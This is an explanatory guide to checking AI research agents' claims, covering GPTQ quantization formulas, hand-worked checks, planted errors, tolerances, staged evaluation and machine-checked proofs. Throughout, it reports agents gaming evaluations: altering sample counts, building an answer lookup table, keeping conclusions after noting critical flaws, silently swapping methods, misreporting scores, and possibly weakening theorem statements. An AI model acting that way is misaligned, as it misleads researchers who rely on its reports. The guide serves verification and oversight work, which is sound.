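# Checking an AI research agent's claims before a full benchmark: formula tests, staged runs and independent reruns

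## What an AI research agent claims, and why to check it before the benchmark

An AI research agent is a language model with tools that plans and runs research steps largely on its own. The model only produces text, so ordinary software runs the commands it writes, saves files, searches the literature and feeds the results back. The model then picks the next step. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes this software as code that wraps a model and gives it memory and tools; Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI are well-known examples. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), counts a system as a research agent if it, rather than a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of research.

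Those stages run from the literature search through hypotheses, experiments and analysis to the write-up. The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, a page in a Harvard engineering handbook, warns that an agent used carelessly produces plausible but unverified claims. A claim is one checkable statement in the agent's report: a formula, a number, a description of method or a conclusion. A report can contain dozens of claims, and perhaps nobody watched the agent arrive at any of them.

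### A running example: rounding the weights of a language model

*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti, Roux and Pokutta, 2026) describes a quantization project that an agent carried out at the Zuse Institute Berlin. Quantization means storing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) at lower precision. Eight billion weights fill 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the model fits on a consumer graphics card. The model loses some accuracy, because four bits can distinguish only sixteen values and nearly every weight has to change slightly.

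GPTQ, a widely used quantization method, limits the error from rounding by adjusting some weights to compensate for others. A layer of the model multiplies its inputs X by a matrix of weights W, and the product WX matters more than any single weight. GPTQ therefore chooses rounded weights Ŵ that keep ‖(W − Ŵ)X‖² small, which is the squared change in the layer's output on some sample text. It rounds W one column at a time, and after each column it adjusts the remaining ones to cancel as much of the new error as possible. It calculates the size of each adjustment using the inverse of the matrix H = 2XXᵀ, which measures how strongly the inputs vary together.

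An example with two weights shows the effect. Both weights are 0.4, their inputs always have the same value x, and only whole-number weights are allowed. Rounding each weight separately gives 0 and 0, so the output drops from 0.8x to 0. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0, adds the lost 0.4 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.8 to 1. The output is then x, which is off by 0.2x instead of 0.8x.

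Columns that GPTQ quantizes late have fewer columns after them to absorb their error, so the order may matter. The Berlin researchers asked their agent whether any order works better than the usual one, and how the answer depends on the model. The agent compared seven orders in a project of 24 experiments.

It needed a benchmark for that, meaning a fixed set of data or tasks with a fixed scoring rule. It used the test portion of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and scored each quantized model by perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. If the model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens (words or pieces of words) that actually occur, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ). A model that guessed evenly among ten tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 10.

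The score also depends partly on chance, for instance on which sample text GPTQ draws for X. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, and repeating the run with new seeds shows how much of a difference in scores is noise. A method's effect can also depend on the model. Llama, Qwen and Gemma are model families, groups of models that share a developer and basic design. The column order that helped enormously on a Llama model had almost no effect on a Gemma model.

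### Where the claim can break

Suppose the agent reports that a new adjustment formula lowers perplexity by 5%. That claim depends on a derivation, a program, a run, a number copied into a report and a conclusion drawn from that number, and any one of these can be wrong even if the others are right.

If the agent loses a factor of two in its derivation, the program passes on only half of each rounding error. In the example above, the second weight becomes 0.6, which still rounds to 1, so the output is the same as with the correct formula. Over many weights, the mistake does reduce the benefit. Squared error is a quadratic function of the adjustment, so, ignoring the later columns' own rounding, an adjustment c times the right size keeps a share 1 − (1 − c)² of the benefit. Half the right adjustment therefore keeps three quarters of it. Perplexity would most likely still be better than with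 plain rounding, and the agent would report a success. If the mistake doubles the adjustment instead, the benefit is 1 − (1 − 2)² = 0, and a good method looks worthless. Nobody could tell either case from a correct implementation of a mediocre idea by looking at the score alone.

A final formula can be correct even when its derivation is flawed. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of agents on open scientific problems, describes a run in which the symbolic derivation produced a negative coefficient but the manuscript printed a positive one. The agent checked the final expression against numerical derivatives and they matched, but it never explained the change of sign. That may be acceptable to someone who only needs the formula, but not to someone who wants to build on the derivation.

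An agent's code may not implement the method described in its report. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave 100 tasks drawn from published science to eight combinations of model and agent software and examined all 800 runs. The code departed from the described method in 72.1% of them. An AI judge with access to the code and logs rated the runs. On 50 runs that human experts had also labelled, the experts had not marked about 15% of the failures the judge flagged, and the judge missed about 19% of the failures they had marked. The 72.1% figure is therefore approximate, but errors of that size would still leave the problem common.

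Trehan and Chopra (2026) give an example of such a gap in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. They tried four times to take a research idea to a finished paper using an agent pipeline built on models from 2025, and three attempts failed. In one of these, the agent was supposed to use a particular method for planning inside a learned simulation of the environment. Training hit time limits with 1% of the steps done, and the agent rewrote the program around a simpler standard method, which it described as more efficient and in line with current research. A score from that program could be accurate, but it would measure the simpler method instead of the one in the original plan.

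Sometimes an agent reports a wrong score because its scoring code has a bug. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on an agent for machine-learning competitions, reproduces such a bug from a contest with three possible outcomes per case. The agent's code stored the true outcomes as names but listed them as the numbers 0, 1 and 2 when it called the scoring function. The function found no matches, so it returned a loss of 0.0, a perfect score, for any predictions. The search program therefore ranked an unremarkable solution as the best so far. A one-minute test with deliberately bad predictions would have exposed the bug.

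Bugs can also make good methods look bad. One of the Berlin agents ran out of memory and concluded that the method did not scale, but the program was building a large matrix it didn't need. Without that matrix, the method clearly beat the baseline. In the GPTQ project, a variant seemed to fail badly until the agent traced the fault to its own code.

An agent can run an experiment correctly and still report the wrong score. *ScientistOne* (2026) presents an audit of five research systems that confirmed 22 errors in reported scores. Some of these scores came from a different stage of the search than the solution the agent submitted. One agent reported a cost in dollars per transfer where the official evaluator computes a combined score, so the figures were not comparable. Another published a headline result of 0.0 and, in the same paper, attributed it to a failed connection to the evaluator.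 ScientistOne's developers did the audit themselves and found no such errors in their own system. An independent audit would be better evidence on that point, but the individual errors are specific enough to be credible without one.

A public leaderboard doesn't guarantee that the measuring instrument worked, either. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) traces ordinary-looking results to a grader that had not run and a cost that the software had counted twice. The evidence covers two leaderboards, and we don't know how common such faults are elsewhere.

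In 77.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent's method did not support its conclusion. More troubling, in 82.5% the agent found a critical problem while reviewing its own work, wrote it down, and then reported the original conclusion unchanged. Someone who reads only the conclusion will miss the warning in the agent's files.

A benchmark reduces this whole chain to one score, and that score can be high for reasons unrelated to the method. The agent of Hambardzumyan and colleagues beat the best published score on 11 of 20 research tasks, but when the researchers audited the solutions by hand, they found that only 6 of the 11 used clean methods. On a set of questions about financial documents, the agent had downloaded the answers and built a lookup table, which scored a perfect 1.0 against a previous best of 0.78. Scoring that solution again would have returned the same 1.0,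 although the agent's other three runs on the task did not beat the previous best.

Another reason to check early is that anyone who waits for the finished report may be unable to find out what happened in the run. Of 24 research systems whose released material Ding and colleagues could classify, 83% came with code but only 38% with the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

### The Zuse Institute rulebook

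*The Agentic Researcher* (March 2026) includes ten "commandments" to put in the instruction file that an agent such as Claude Code reads at the start of a session. Zimmer and colleagues wrote each one after seeing a specific failure. For example, one of their agents changed the number of evaluation samples to save time, which happened to improve its scores and gave it an unfair advantage over competing methods. The rules now forbid any change to the evaluation.

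Four of the rules bear directly on checking claims:

- *Verify before claiming.* The agent assumes that it is wrong until it has tried to refute the claim with a verification script, a short program that returns pass or fail, and it then grades the claim by how far the check got.
- *Make it work before moving on.* A crash counts as a bug to find and fix, never as evidence against the method.
- *One variable per experiment.* The agent changes exactly one thing at a time, because after two changes nobody can say which of them moved the score.
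- *Evaluate in tiers.* A run of seconds shows whether the program crashes and a run of minutes on a small subset whether there is any signal, but only the full evaluation supports a conclusion.

The remaining rules tell the agent to keep its promises, look up every source it cites, finish whatever needs no human input before reporting, work out the largest possible gain before pursuing it, and record every experiment, including failures. Zimmer and colleagues preferred rules that a person could see the agent break, which excluded "Be rigorous."

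The main text supports the rules with six case studies, three on language models and three in mathematics, but doesn't compare agents with and without the rules. The people who wrote the rules also ran the projects and chose which to present. They mention "significant improvements" from requiring numerical checks, but give no figures. The cases do show that such checks can catch real errors, since one in an optimization project revealed an inverted bound. In the GPTQ project, the agent tested its formulas on small matrices before any benchmark and found them sound. It remains unknown how many errors the agents would have caught without the rules, and how many went undetected despite them. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper on its 2026 site, but the listing adds no evidence that the rules work.

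An agent may also ignore a rule in its instruction file. Trehan and Chopra told their coding agent to search for the most recent version of a library, but it skipped the search and installed an old one. The models they used are more than a year old, but anyone judging an agent's work still needs to see the output of a check, because an instruction to run it is weak evidence that the agent did.

### The order of the checks and their cost

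The order of the checks depends mostly on how long each one takes. Comparing a derived formula with a direct calculation on a small matrix takes seconds on a laptop, and so does a first run that only tests whether the program finishes. A run on a small subset takes minutes, and so does rerunning it to check a suspicious failure or a success that looks too good. It is therefore better to investigate such results before the full benchmark.

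After that, the unit is the GPU-hour, one graphics processor working for one hour. Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave their agent eight GPUs for up to 72 hours per competition, or 576 GPU-hours. If a search relied on the agent's own scores, a bug like the 0.0 loss could waste nearly all of that time. Repetition multiplies the compute needed, so comparing two methods on five model families with three seeds each takes 30 full evaluations. Recomputing the reported numbers comes last because it needs finished results. It takes minutes if the agent saved its predictions and the other person only has to score them, but GPU-hours if that person has to run the models again.

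## Testing a derived formula on small inputs

An agent often needs a formula that nobody has written down in that exact form, such as the right adjustment for a rounded weight under a new quantization scheme. The quickest way to test the formula is to compare its result with a reference computation, which calculates the same quantity directly from its definition, without the formula's shortcuts. The reference computation is slower, but on a small enough input it takes a fraction of a second. If the two results differ by more than the tolerance (the largest difference that still counts as agreement), at least one of them is wrong.

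*The Agentic Researcher* gives a missing factor of two as a typical error that a brute-force calculation on a small instance can catch before the agent builds anything on the formula.

### How often agents get formulas wrong

Nobody seems to have measured how many sign or index errors agents make per formula. The best evidence comes from physics, where *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked six combinations of model and agent software to reproduce the numerical results of 30 published papers from scratch. Experts had already reproduced every result, so the graders had the right numbers. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the method but only 21% for the accuracy of its data. No agent completely reproduced any of the papers.

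The most widespread failure was that agents described an equation correctly but coded it wrongly, with mistakes in signs, normalization or index conventions. Qiu and colleagues give examples but no count. One agent reversed the condition under which electrons escape from an atom, and so excluded the main escape routes from its simulation. Another left out a reordering step before an inverse Fourier transform, which shifted a light pulse by 500 femtoseconds, out of its expected time window. Programs with such mistakes often finished without an error message. Comparing intermediate values with known cases would have exposed many of the mistakes, but the agents rarely did this.

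Those models are now well behind the best ones, but newer systems still make errors of this kind. *LQCDMaster* (2026), on an agent system that writes code for simulating the strong nuclear force, lists the mistakes in the agent's first drafts. Two were index errors, which software found by inspecting the code, and two were sign or phase errors, which only a numerical comparison revealed. In *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), a physicist and an agent built cosmology software over 57 sessions and documented 15 problems. The agent had swapped odd and even terms in one routine, and it had to match some coefficients against an existing 14,000-line program. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) attributes 58 scientific errors to Claude Opus 5 on 119 engineering tasks. In 24 of the 58, the agent worked from a wrong or incomplete scientific object, definition or abstraction. That category is much broader than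 sign errors, so the figure is weak evidence of how common sign errors are.

### The procedure

1. Write the derivation out line by line before writing any code, and define every symbol. *The Agentic Researcher* has extra rules for mathematical projects that demand this, down to writing Gⱼⱼ instead of Gⱼ for a diagonal entry of a matrix.
2. Code the reference computation from the definition. It may be slow and clumsy, but it must not contain the derived formula or any intermediate step of the derivation.
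3. Draw small random inputs. A 3×5 matrix is better than a 4×4 one, because a program that confuses rows with columns will usually crash on it.
4. Compare every output, including intermediate values and any error the formula predicts for itself.
5. Try edge cases, such as all zeros, a single row, two identical rows, or the largest allowed value.
6. Plant an error in the formula and confirm that the test now fails.

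A reference computation can easily repeat the error it is supposed to detect. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that implemented a published physical model and left out a term from one of its equations. The model's original paper had left out the same term. If the agent had also written its reference computation from that paper's equation, the two programs would have agreed and both would have been wrong. Writing the reference computation from the definition avoids copying such an error, though an agent that misunderstands the definition can still make the same mistake in both programs.

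A nuclear physics task from Qiu and colleagues shows why every output needs checking. The agent replaced a set of coupled equations with a much simpler one. The total binding energies and nuclear radii came out reasonably well, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV, against a tolerance of 0.5 MeV. Someone who checked only the binding energies would have accepted the program.

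When a direct calculation isn't feasible even for a small input, the tester can check properties that any correct answer must have. *Beyond Plausible Code* (Sharma, 2026) describes agents that write scientific programs under tests based on physical first principles. The resulting combustion program matched a human expert's with a mean error of 0.0031%. The tester can also compare results with published numbers. One of the Berlin agents rebuilt an existing method for counting the operating states of power networks and compared its counts with the published tables before searching for anything new.

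### The GPTQ update by hand

The adjustment that GPTQ makes after rounding a weight is simple enough to check by hand on a layer with two weights and three input samples. Across the samples, the first weight's input is x₁ = (1, 1, 0) and the second's is x₂ = (1, 0, 1), which are the two rows of X. If GPTQ rounds the first weight down by 0.3, how much should the second weight change?

The reference computation uses only the definition of the squared output error, with no matrix inverse. If the second weight changes by d, the layer's output changes by −0.3·x₁ + d·x₂ = (d − 0.3, −0.3, d), and the squared error is (d − 0.3)² + 0.09 + d². This error is 0.18 at d = 0 and 0.14 at both d = 0.1 and d = 0.2. Its minimum is 0.135, at d = 0.15.

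The formula goes another way. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, take it from an earlier quantization method, and *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) traces that method back to Optimal Brain Surgeon, a framework for removing weights from a network. If q is the weight being rounded, the change in all the weights is

δ = −(w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq · (H⁻¹)_:,q

where quant(w_q) is the rounded value, [H⁻¹]_qq is a diagonal entry of the inverse of H, and (H⁻¹)_:,q is the column it stands in. Here H = 2XXᵀ has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 4), so its inverse has the rows (1/3, −1/6) and (−1/6, 1/3). Dividing 0.3 by 1/3 gives 0.9, and −0.9 times the first column gives δ = (−0.3, +0.15). That agrees with the reference computation.

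The same derivation predicts a squared error of ½ · 0.3² / [H⁻¹]₁₁ = 0.135. The table shows how a planted error affects each quantity.

| Version of the formula | Change in the two weights | Actual squared error | Predicted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (−0.3, +0.15) | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| No compensation | (−0.3, 0) | 0.18 | 0.135 |
| Sign of the compensation flipped | (−0.3, −0.15) | 0.315 | 0.135 |
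| The 2 missing from H | (−0.3, +0.15) | 0.135 | 0.0675 |

A flipped sign makes the result worse than doing nothing, and any comparison of the weights reveals it. The missing 2 is harder to find. H⁻¹ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the update, so a constant factor cancels and a test of the update alone passes. Only the predicted error is wrong, at half what it should be. This doesn't matter if the agent only uses the prediction to rank weights, but it does if the agent adds it to another quantity or prints it in a report.

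A factor of two that seems to be missing may only reflect a different convention, so anyone checking the formula should first find out which quantity the program is meant to calculate. The score the earlier method used to choose the next weight omits the ½, so in this example it is 0.27, twice the true error. This is harmless because the method only looks for the smallest score. A program that leaves out both the ½ and the 2 correctly predicts 0.135.

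The choice of input matters just as much. Suppose x₂ is (1, −1, 0) instead. The two rows are now orthogonal, meaning their products sum to zero, so changing the second weight cannot cancel any of the first weight's error. The correct compensation is 0, which stays 0 when its sign is flipped, so a formula with the wrong sign still passes the test. Random rows are almost never exactly orthogonal, but the simple inputs that people and agents like to pick, such as the identity matrix, often have orthogonal rows.

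Two weights are also too few to expose one plausible indexing mistake. After rounding a weight, the program must remove it from H and use the inverse of what remains. The mistake is to keep the old inverse and just skip the finished row. A test with two weights can't catch this, because no weight is left to adjust after the second is rounded. A test with three weights and the inputs (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) can. If GPTQ rounds the second weight down by 0.3, the third should go up by 0.15, but with the old inverse it goes up by only 0.10.

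Another check needs no reference computation and works at any size. After a correct update, the change in the output must be orthogonal to the input of every weight not yet rounded, because otherwise adjusting those weights further would reduce the error. In the two-weight example, the change is (−0.15, −0.3, 0.15), and its dot product with x₂ = (1, 0, 1) is zero.

### Planted errors and calibration cases

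A verification script that has only returned "pass" may be comparing a number with itself. Planting an error in the formula takes a minute and shows whether the script can detect it. A flipped sign, a missing factor and an index shifted by one are good errors to try first because agents make them in real derivations.

*Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) proposes planting errors in published articles to test whether an AI system can spot them, and two of its warnings also apply to formula tests. First, algebra alone can reveal a crude error such as a random sign flip, so a system may find it without understanding the physics. Subtler errors are internally consistent, such as a formula applied outside the range where it holds. Second, the tester must make sure that the planted error really is an error. For example, removing the factor of 2 from H leaves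 the GPTQ update correct, so a test of the update should pass.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) made a version of this compulsory. In the system's autonomous mode, an agent picks an open problem and writes the program that will score solutions to it. The agent must also supply at least four calibration cases (inputs with known outcomes), and software that the agent cannot change runs them. The scoring program must reproduce the stated values of valid cases, and it must reject invalid ones or score them no higher than the starting solution. Another agent then tries to construct invalid solutions that the program accepts. In each of three runs, the program withstood between 18 and 24 such attempts.

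These checks still missed a serious mistake in one run. The task was to find a sorting network for 31 inputs with as few steps as possible. A sorting network is a fixed list of compare-and-swap steps that sorts any numbers it is given. The record was 180 steps. The agent had entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so a network with 186 steps scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. The calibration cases tested whether the program returned the right values, but not whether better solutions scored higher. No agent found a network with 179 steps, so no discovery was lost, but the system would not have reported one. Ganesan recommends adding a check on the order of the scores. A formula test can include the same kind of check by using two inputs when it is already known which one should give the larger answer.

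Calibration also shows how often a checker rejects correct work. Ganesan's final referee program for a search for new planets rejected all 80 fake signals, but it accepted only 47 of 60 known candidates. Testing it only on the fakes would not have revealed that it rejected the other 13 candidates.

### Setting the tolerance

Computers store numbers to about 16 significant digits in double precision and about 7 in single precision, so a correct formula and a correct reference computation usually differ in the last few digits. For a small matrix formula in double precision, a relative tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ is normally more than enough to allow for this rounding error. Missing factors and flipped signs change the answer by tens of percent, so the exact tolerance hardly matters. It matters more when the reference computation is approximate.

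Gradients are the usual example. A gradient lists how fast a function's value changes as each input changes, and training a model depends on getting it right. The standard reference computation is a finite difference. It evaluates the function slightly to either side of a point x and takes the slope:

f′(x) ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

Choosing the step size h involves a tradeoff between truncation error and rounding error. The slope over a finite step differs from the slope at the point by a truncation error of about h²/6 times the third derivative of f. A smaller h reduces this error. But if h is very small, the two function values agree in nearly all their digits, and subtracting them leaves mostly rounding error. The resulting error in the slope is about ε/h times the size of f, where ε is the relative error of storing one number, roughly 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision and 6×10⁻⁸ in single.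 If f and its third derivative are both around 1, the sum h²/6 + ε/h is smallest at h = (3ε)^(1/3).

The one-sided difference (f(x + h) − f(x)) / h needs one fewer function evaluation per input but has a larger truncation error. The table gives the best step h and the remaining error, assuming that f and its derivatives are all around 1.

| Finite difference | Best h, single precision | Remaining error | Best h, double precision | Remaining error |
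|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 5×10⁻⁴ | 5×10⁻⁴ | 2×10⁻⁸ | 2×10⁻⁸ |
| Two-sided | 6×10⁻³ | 2×10⁻⁵ | 7×10⁻⁶ | 2×10⁻¹¹ |

A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ is reasonable for a two-sided difference in double precision but far too strict in single precision. For example, the slope of eˣ at x = 0 is exactly 1, but a two-sided difference with h = 10⁻⁶ gives about 0.983 in single precision. An agent that saw this result might change a correct derivative.

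If the comparison fails for an unknown reason, repeating it with several step sizes helps. While truncation error dominates, making the step size h ten times smaller makes the two-sided error a hundred times smaller. If the formula is wrong, the difference settles at a fixed nonzero value. A formula that passes may still have a flawed derivation, as in the *Into the Unknown* run with the unexplained change of sign.

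A deliberate approximation calls for a different remedy. Frantar and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of H, 1% of its average value, to keep the calculation stable. In the two-weight example this turns the compensation from 0.15 into about 0.1485. A strict test would fail a correct program, and raising the tolerance to 1% would also let through any real error of that size. It is better to put the same constant into the reference computation or switch it off during the test. (Benchmark scores need tolerances of another kind, because they vary by chance.)

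### Why a few random inputs go a long way

Three or four random inputs can test a polynomial formula well, even though it has infinitely many possible inputs, because a wrong formula rarely matches the right one when the inputs come from a large enough range. For example, (a + b)² and the wrong formula a² + b² differ by 2ab, which is zero only if a or b is zero. If a and b are random digits from 0 to 9, the wrong formula passes in 19 cases out of 100. If they are random integers from a range of a million values, it almost never passes.

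The Schwartz–Zippel lemma generalizes this. If two different polynomials have total degree at most d, and the tester draws each variable independently from N possible values, the chance that they agree is at most d/N, however many variables there are. With degree 10 and a million values, a wrong formula has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing a test on one random input, and at most a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of passing on three independent inputs. The GPTQ update is a ratio of polynomials, so the lemma applies after multiplying both sides by the denominators. The lemma assumes exact arithmetic, which integers and fractions provide, and that nobody chose the inputs to suit the formula. It also explains why an agent should never test only with zeros and ones, where wrong formulas are unusually likely to give the right answer.

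Freivalds' test similarly checks whether a matrix product AB equals C by drawing a vector r of random zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If AB and C differ at an entry in column j, switching rⱼ between 0 and 1 changes A(Br) − Cr, so at most one of the two values can give A(Br) = Cr. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most ½, and twenty independent rounds with probability less than one in a million. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, one round takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for calculating the product directly.

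That makes it possible to test a matrix calculation at its real size, which is sometimes necessary. Frantar and colleagues found that repeatedly updating H⁻¹ accumulates rounding errors until the matrix loses a property GPTQ depends on, and GPTQ then adjusts the weights in the wrong directions. This almost certainly happens in at least a few layers of models larger than a few billion parameters. They avoided the problem by computing the needed rows in advance with a Cholesky decomposition, which is more stable. Multiplying a random vector by the updated inverse and then by the matching part of H should return the same vector, but at full size it would return a different one. No test on a 3×5 matrix would have revealed this error.

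### Three projects that used such tests

In the quantization project from Berlin, the agent wrote a script with five numerical tests of its error-propagation and refinement formulas and ran them on 32×64 and 32×128 matrices. All five passed. The record also includes a known approximation in how the agent's variant propagates errors within a chunk of columns. Recording this is useful because anyone who later finds a small discrepancy will know where to look first.

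The record mentions no planted error, so a reader cannot tell whether the tests were able to fail. GPTQ as Frantar and colleagues published it handles 128 columns at a time and updates the remaining columns after each block. If the agent's code kept that block size, a matrix with 64 or 128 columns fit in one block, and the update between blocks went untested. A test with five columns and a block size of two would cover that update. The tests also could not check the rest of the program, where a bug in the scaling factor calculation surfaced only when a benchmark result looked catastrophic.

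The agent had a clearer success in a project on optimization. The program Boscia looks for the best combination of whole-number decisions and saves time by discarding combinations that cannot beat the best solution so far. Its existing rule for this, dual tightening, considered one decision at a time, and the agent derived a rule for groups of decisions.

For example, suppose a company has two depots open. Closing one would add a cost of 3, closing the other would add 4, and the company already has a plan with an added cost of 5. Closing both would add 7, so any plan at least as good as the existing one must keep at least one depot open. A program can list all four combinations and confirm that this rule discards only the one that adds 7. If someone reversed the rule to "at most one depot stays open", it would discard the plan that keeps both, which is the best of the four.

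The agent's first derivation had this type of error: an inverted bound in the "at least" version of the rule. The agent found the mistake before building the rule into Boscia, by running 2,387 symbolic checks and 487 numerical checks that covered every combination in small instances. *The Agentic Researcher* does not say which set of checks caught it. The number of checks is a limited measure of thoroughness, since a thousand checks of nearly the same case are worth little more than one. The exhaustive numerical checks deserve more weight because they cover every case within a small instance. Boscia later found the same optimal values with and without the new rule on all 33 benchmark instances, which is good evidence that the corrected version discards nothing it should keep.

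In another project, the agent studied the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which minimizes a function over a limited region. It proved that on certain curved regions, described by a number p, the worst-case error shrinks no faster than 1/T^(p/(p−1)) after T steps. For p = 3 that is 1/T^1.5, so in the worst case doubling the number of steps cuts the error by a factor of about 2.8. The agent first estimated the constants in the proof from simulations, then derived exact expressions and compared the two. In more than 30 checks using BigFloat, a number format that can carry many more digits than double precision, the constants agreed to within 0.2%.

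The values have too many digits for rounding to explain a difference of 0.2%. The more likely cause is that a simulation stops after finitely many steps, while the constants describe long-run behavior. Agreement this close rules out a missing factor of two, but not a missing term of 0.1%. The proof covers p ≥ 3. Simulations suggest the same rate for p between 2 and 3, but the algorithm's path is less regular there and the proof no longer works, so the rate in that range remains unproven.

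### A pattern that holds seven times and then fails

Leaving that case open was sensible, because numerical patterns can stop without warning. The Borwein integrals, named after the mathematicians David and Jonathan Borwein, are the standard example. The integral of sin(x)/x from 0 to infinity is π/2. It is still π/2 when the integrand is multiplied by the same function with x/3 in place of x, and it stays π/2 as factors with x/5, x/7, x/9, x/11 and x/13 are included in turn. The pattern holds for these seven cases, but including the factor with x/15 makes the integral slightly smaller than π/2.

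*Integration by differentiation* (2016) gives the drop as about 1.5 parts in 100 billion. An agent would have found no exception in the first seven cases, and would have missed the one in the eighth if it had used a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰. *When random walkers help solving intriguing integrals* (2019) mentions a related family that holds for 56 cases and fails at the 57th.

The same paper explains the failure with a random walk. A walker starts at 0 and takes a random step between −1 and 1, then smaller random steps of up to 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on in either direction. The integral is proportional to the probability density of ending at 0. After the first step the density is flat between −1 and 1, and the smaller steps average it over a window around 0. As long as those steps cannot add up to more than 1, the window lies inside the flat part and the average does not change. The sum 1/3 + 1/5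 + … + 1/13 is about 0.955, but adding 1/15 brings it to about 1.022, so the window reaches just past the edge. The smaller steps carry the walker that far only if nearly all of them are close to their maximum and point the same way, which happens about once in 68 billion walks.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma does not apply here, because it bounds the risk for one identity between polynomials of known degree. This is a sequence of separate identities, so passing the first seven does not imply that the eighth holds. If an agent claims that a formula holds for all n, small tests can refute the claim but cannot prove it. The counterexample-first rule in *The Agentic Researcher* uses such tests well by having the agent search small and boundary cases for a counterexample before it attempts a proof.

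### Symbolic checks and machine-checked proof

A symbolic check uses variables instead of numbers. Algebra software expands both sides of a formula and confirms that their difference is zero, which covers all values of the variables at once and needs no tolerance for rounding error. The check usually applies to one fixed size, such as a matrix with three rows, so it would not prove a claim about every size n. It can also miss exceptions if the software simplifies too freely. For example, replacing x/x with 1 hides the case x = 0, where x/x is undefined.

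A machine-checked proof can cover inputs of every size. The agent writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) used Lean for programs that nobody can test numerically, because they are too large for ordinary computers to simulate and the quantum computers that could run them don't exist yet. One program their agents wrote simulates fusion fuel on 4,338 logical qubits, using roughly a twelfth of the resources of the best earlier design.

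Their work on the arcsine function allows a direct comparison of testing and proof. The agents first limited themselves to circuits that an ordinary computer can simulate, so each test took seconds. This reduced the number of qubits multiplied by the number of resource-intensive operations from over 108 million to 415,000. They then dropped the limit and relied on proofs in Lean, which reduced this figure by another 11%, to 370,000. Almost all of the improvement came from the search with quick tests, and proof was essential only for circuits that an ordinary computer couldn't simulate.

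Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta also put numerical work first in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*. Their system computes the best coefficients of an optimization method numerically, asks a language model for a matching formula and a proof, and then has the proof written in Lean. It produced machine-checked convergence theorems for two methods, one of them new. The agents ran on a $200-a-month subscription, so smaller laboratories can afford formal proof too. Kim and colleagues accept a claim of formal verification only if it comes with the checker's actual output.

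The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the stated theorem, so the remaining risk is mostly in the statement itself. An agent that can edit the files may weaken the theorem, change a definition or add a convenient axiom, and the kernel will then accept a valid proof of a less interesting result. Shirobokov and colleagues therefore freeze the specification before the search starts. A program that the agents do not control checks that every submission leaves the target theorems, definitions and permitted axioms unchanged. The researchers then have to read only the specification, which they do before the run.

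They do have to read the specification carefully. If the GPTQ specification defined H without the 2 but kept the formula for the predicted error, an honest agent would fail to prove that formula. If it left out the 2 and covered only the update, the proof would succeed, and nobody would learn that the program's predicted errors are half what they should be. So it makes sense to test the specification on a small example before freezing it. For the two-weight layer, it should give an update of (−0.3, +0.15) and an error of 0.135. A proof about exact numbers also doesn't cover rounding errors in the code that runs on the graphics card.

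## Running the evaluation in stages, from seconds to the full benchmark

A formula can be correct and still improve nothing, and the program that uses it can crash six hours into a run. *The Agentic Researcher* therefore has the agent evaluate each idea in three tiers, or stages, of increasing cost, and only the score from the last one goes into the report. For a new column order in GPTQ, the tiers might look like this:

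| Tier | What the agent runs | A good result means | A bad result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (seconds) | One layer, a few sentences of text | The program works from start to finish | There is a bug to fix |
| 2 (minutes) | A small model, part of WikiText | The full evaluation is worth starting | There may be a bug; the idea is still untested |
| 3 (hours) | The full-size models, all of the test text | The order helps on these models | The order doesn't help on these models, if the code is right |

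Without the rule, an agent may waste a full benchmark run on every minor edit, or drop a good idea because it had no effect on a toy problem.

Tier 1 is most useful if it covers the whole program, including the steps that score the model and save the results. Otherwise, a crash in those steps would come after the part that uses the most compute.

### Early checks in automated research systems

Some recent systems put a check of this kind before every training run. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that invent variants of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for improving a language model's reasoning. Each variant needs its own training run on eight GPUs. Before that run, the system checks whether the code matches the proposed algorithm and gives it a short trial run. If something is wrong, the agent revises the code before training, up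 to a fixed number of attempts.

The system evaluated 63 variants, and the best raised the average score from 47.8 to 52.5. That result measures the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the early check contributed.

In *CliffSearch*, Mroueh, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) present IBM's system of the same name, which does only part of its checking before the benchmark. Ordinary software first rejects code in the wrong format, but an AI reviewer doesn't judge whether the method is correct until the benchmark has run. This lets the reviewer read error messages from the run, but incorrect programs use up benchmark time. All the language model calls in one search cost less than about $10, and the benchmark took most of the running time, so another review before the benchmark would be cheap.

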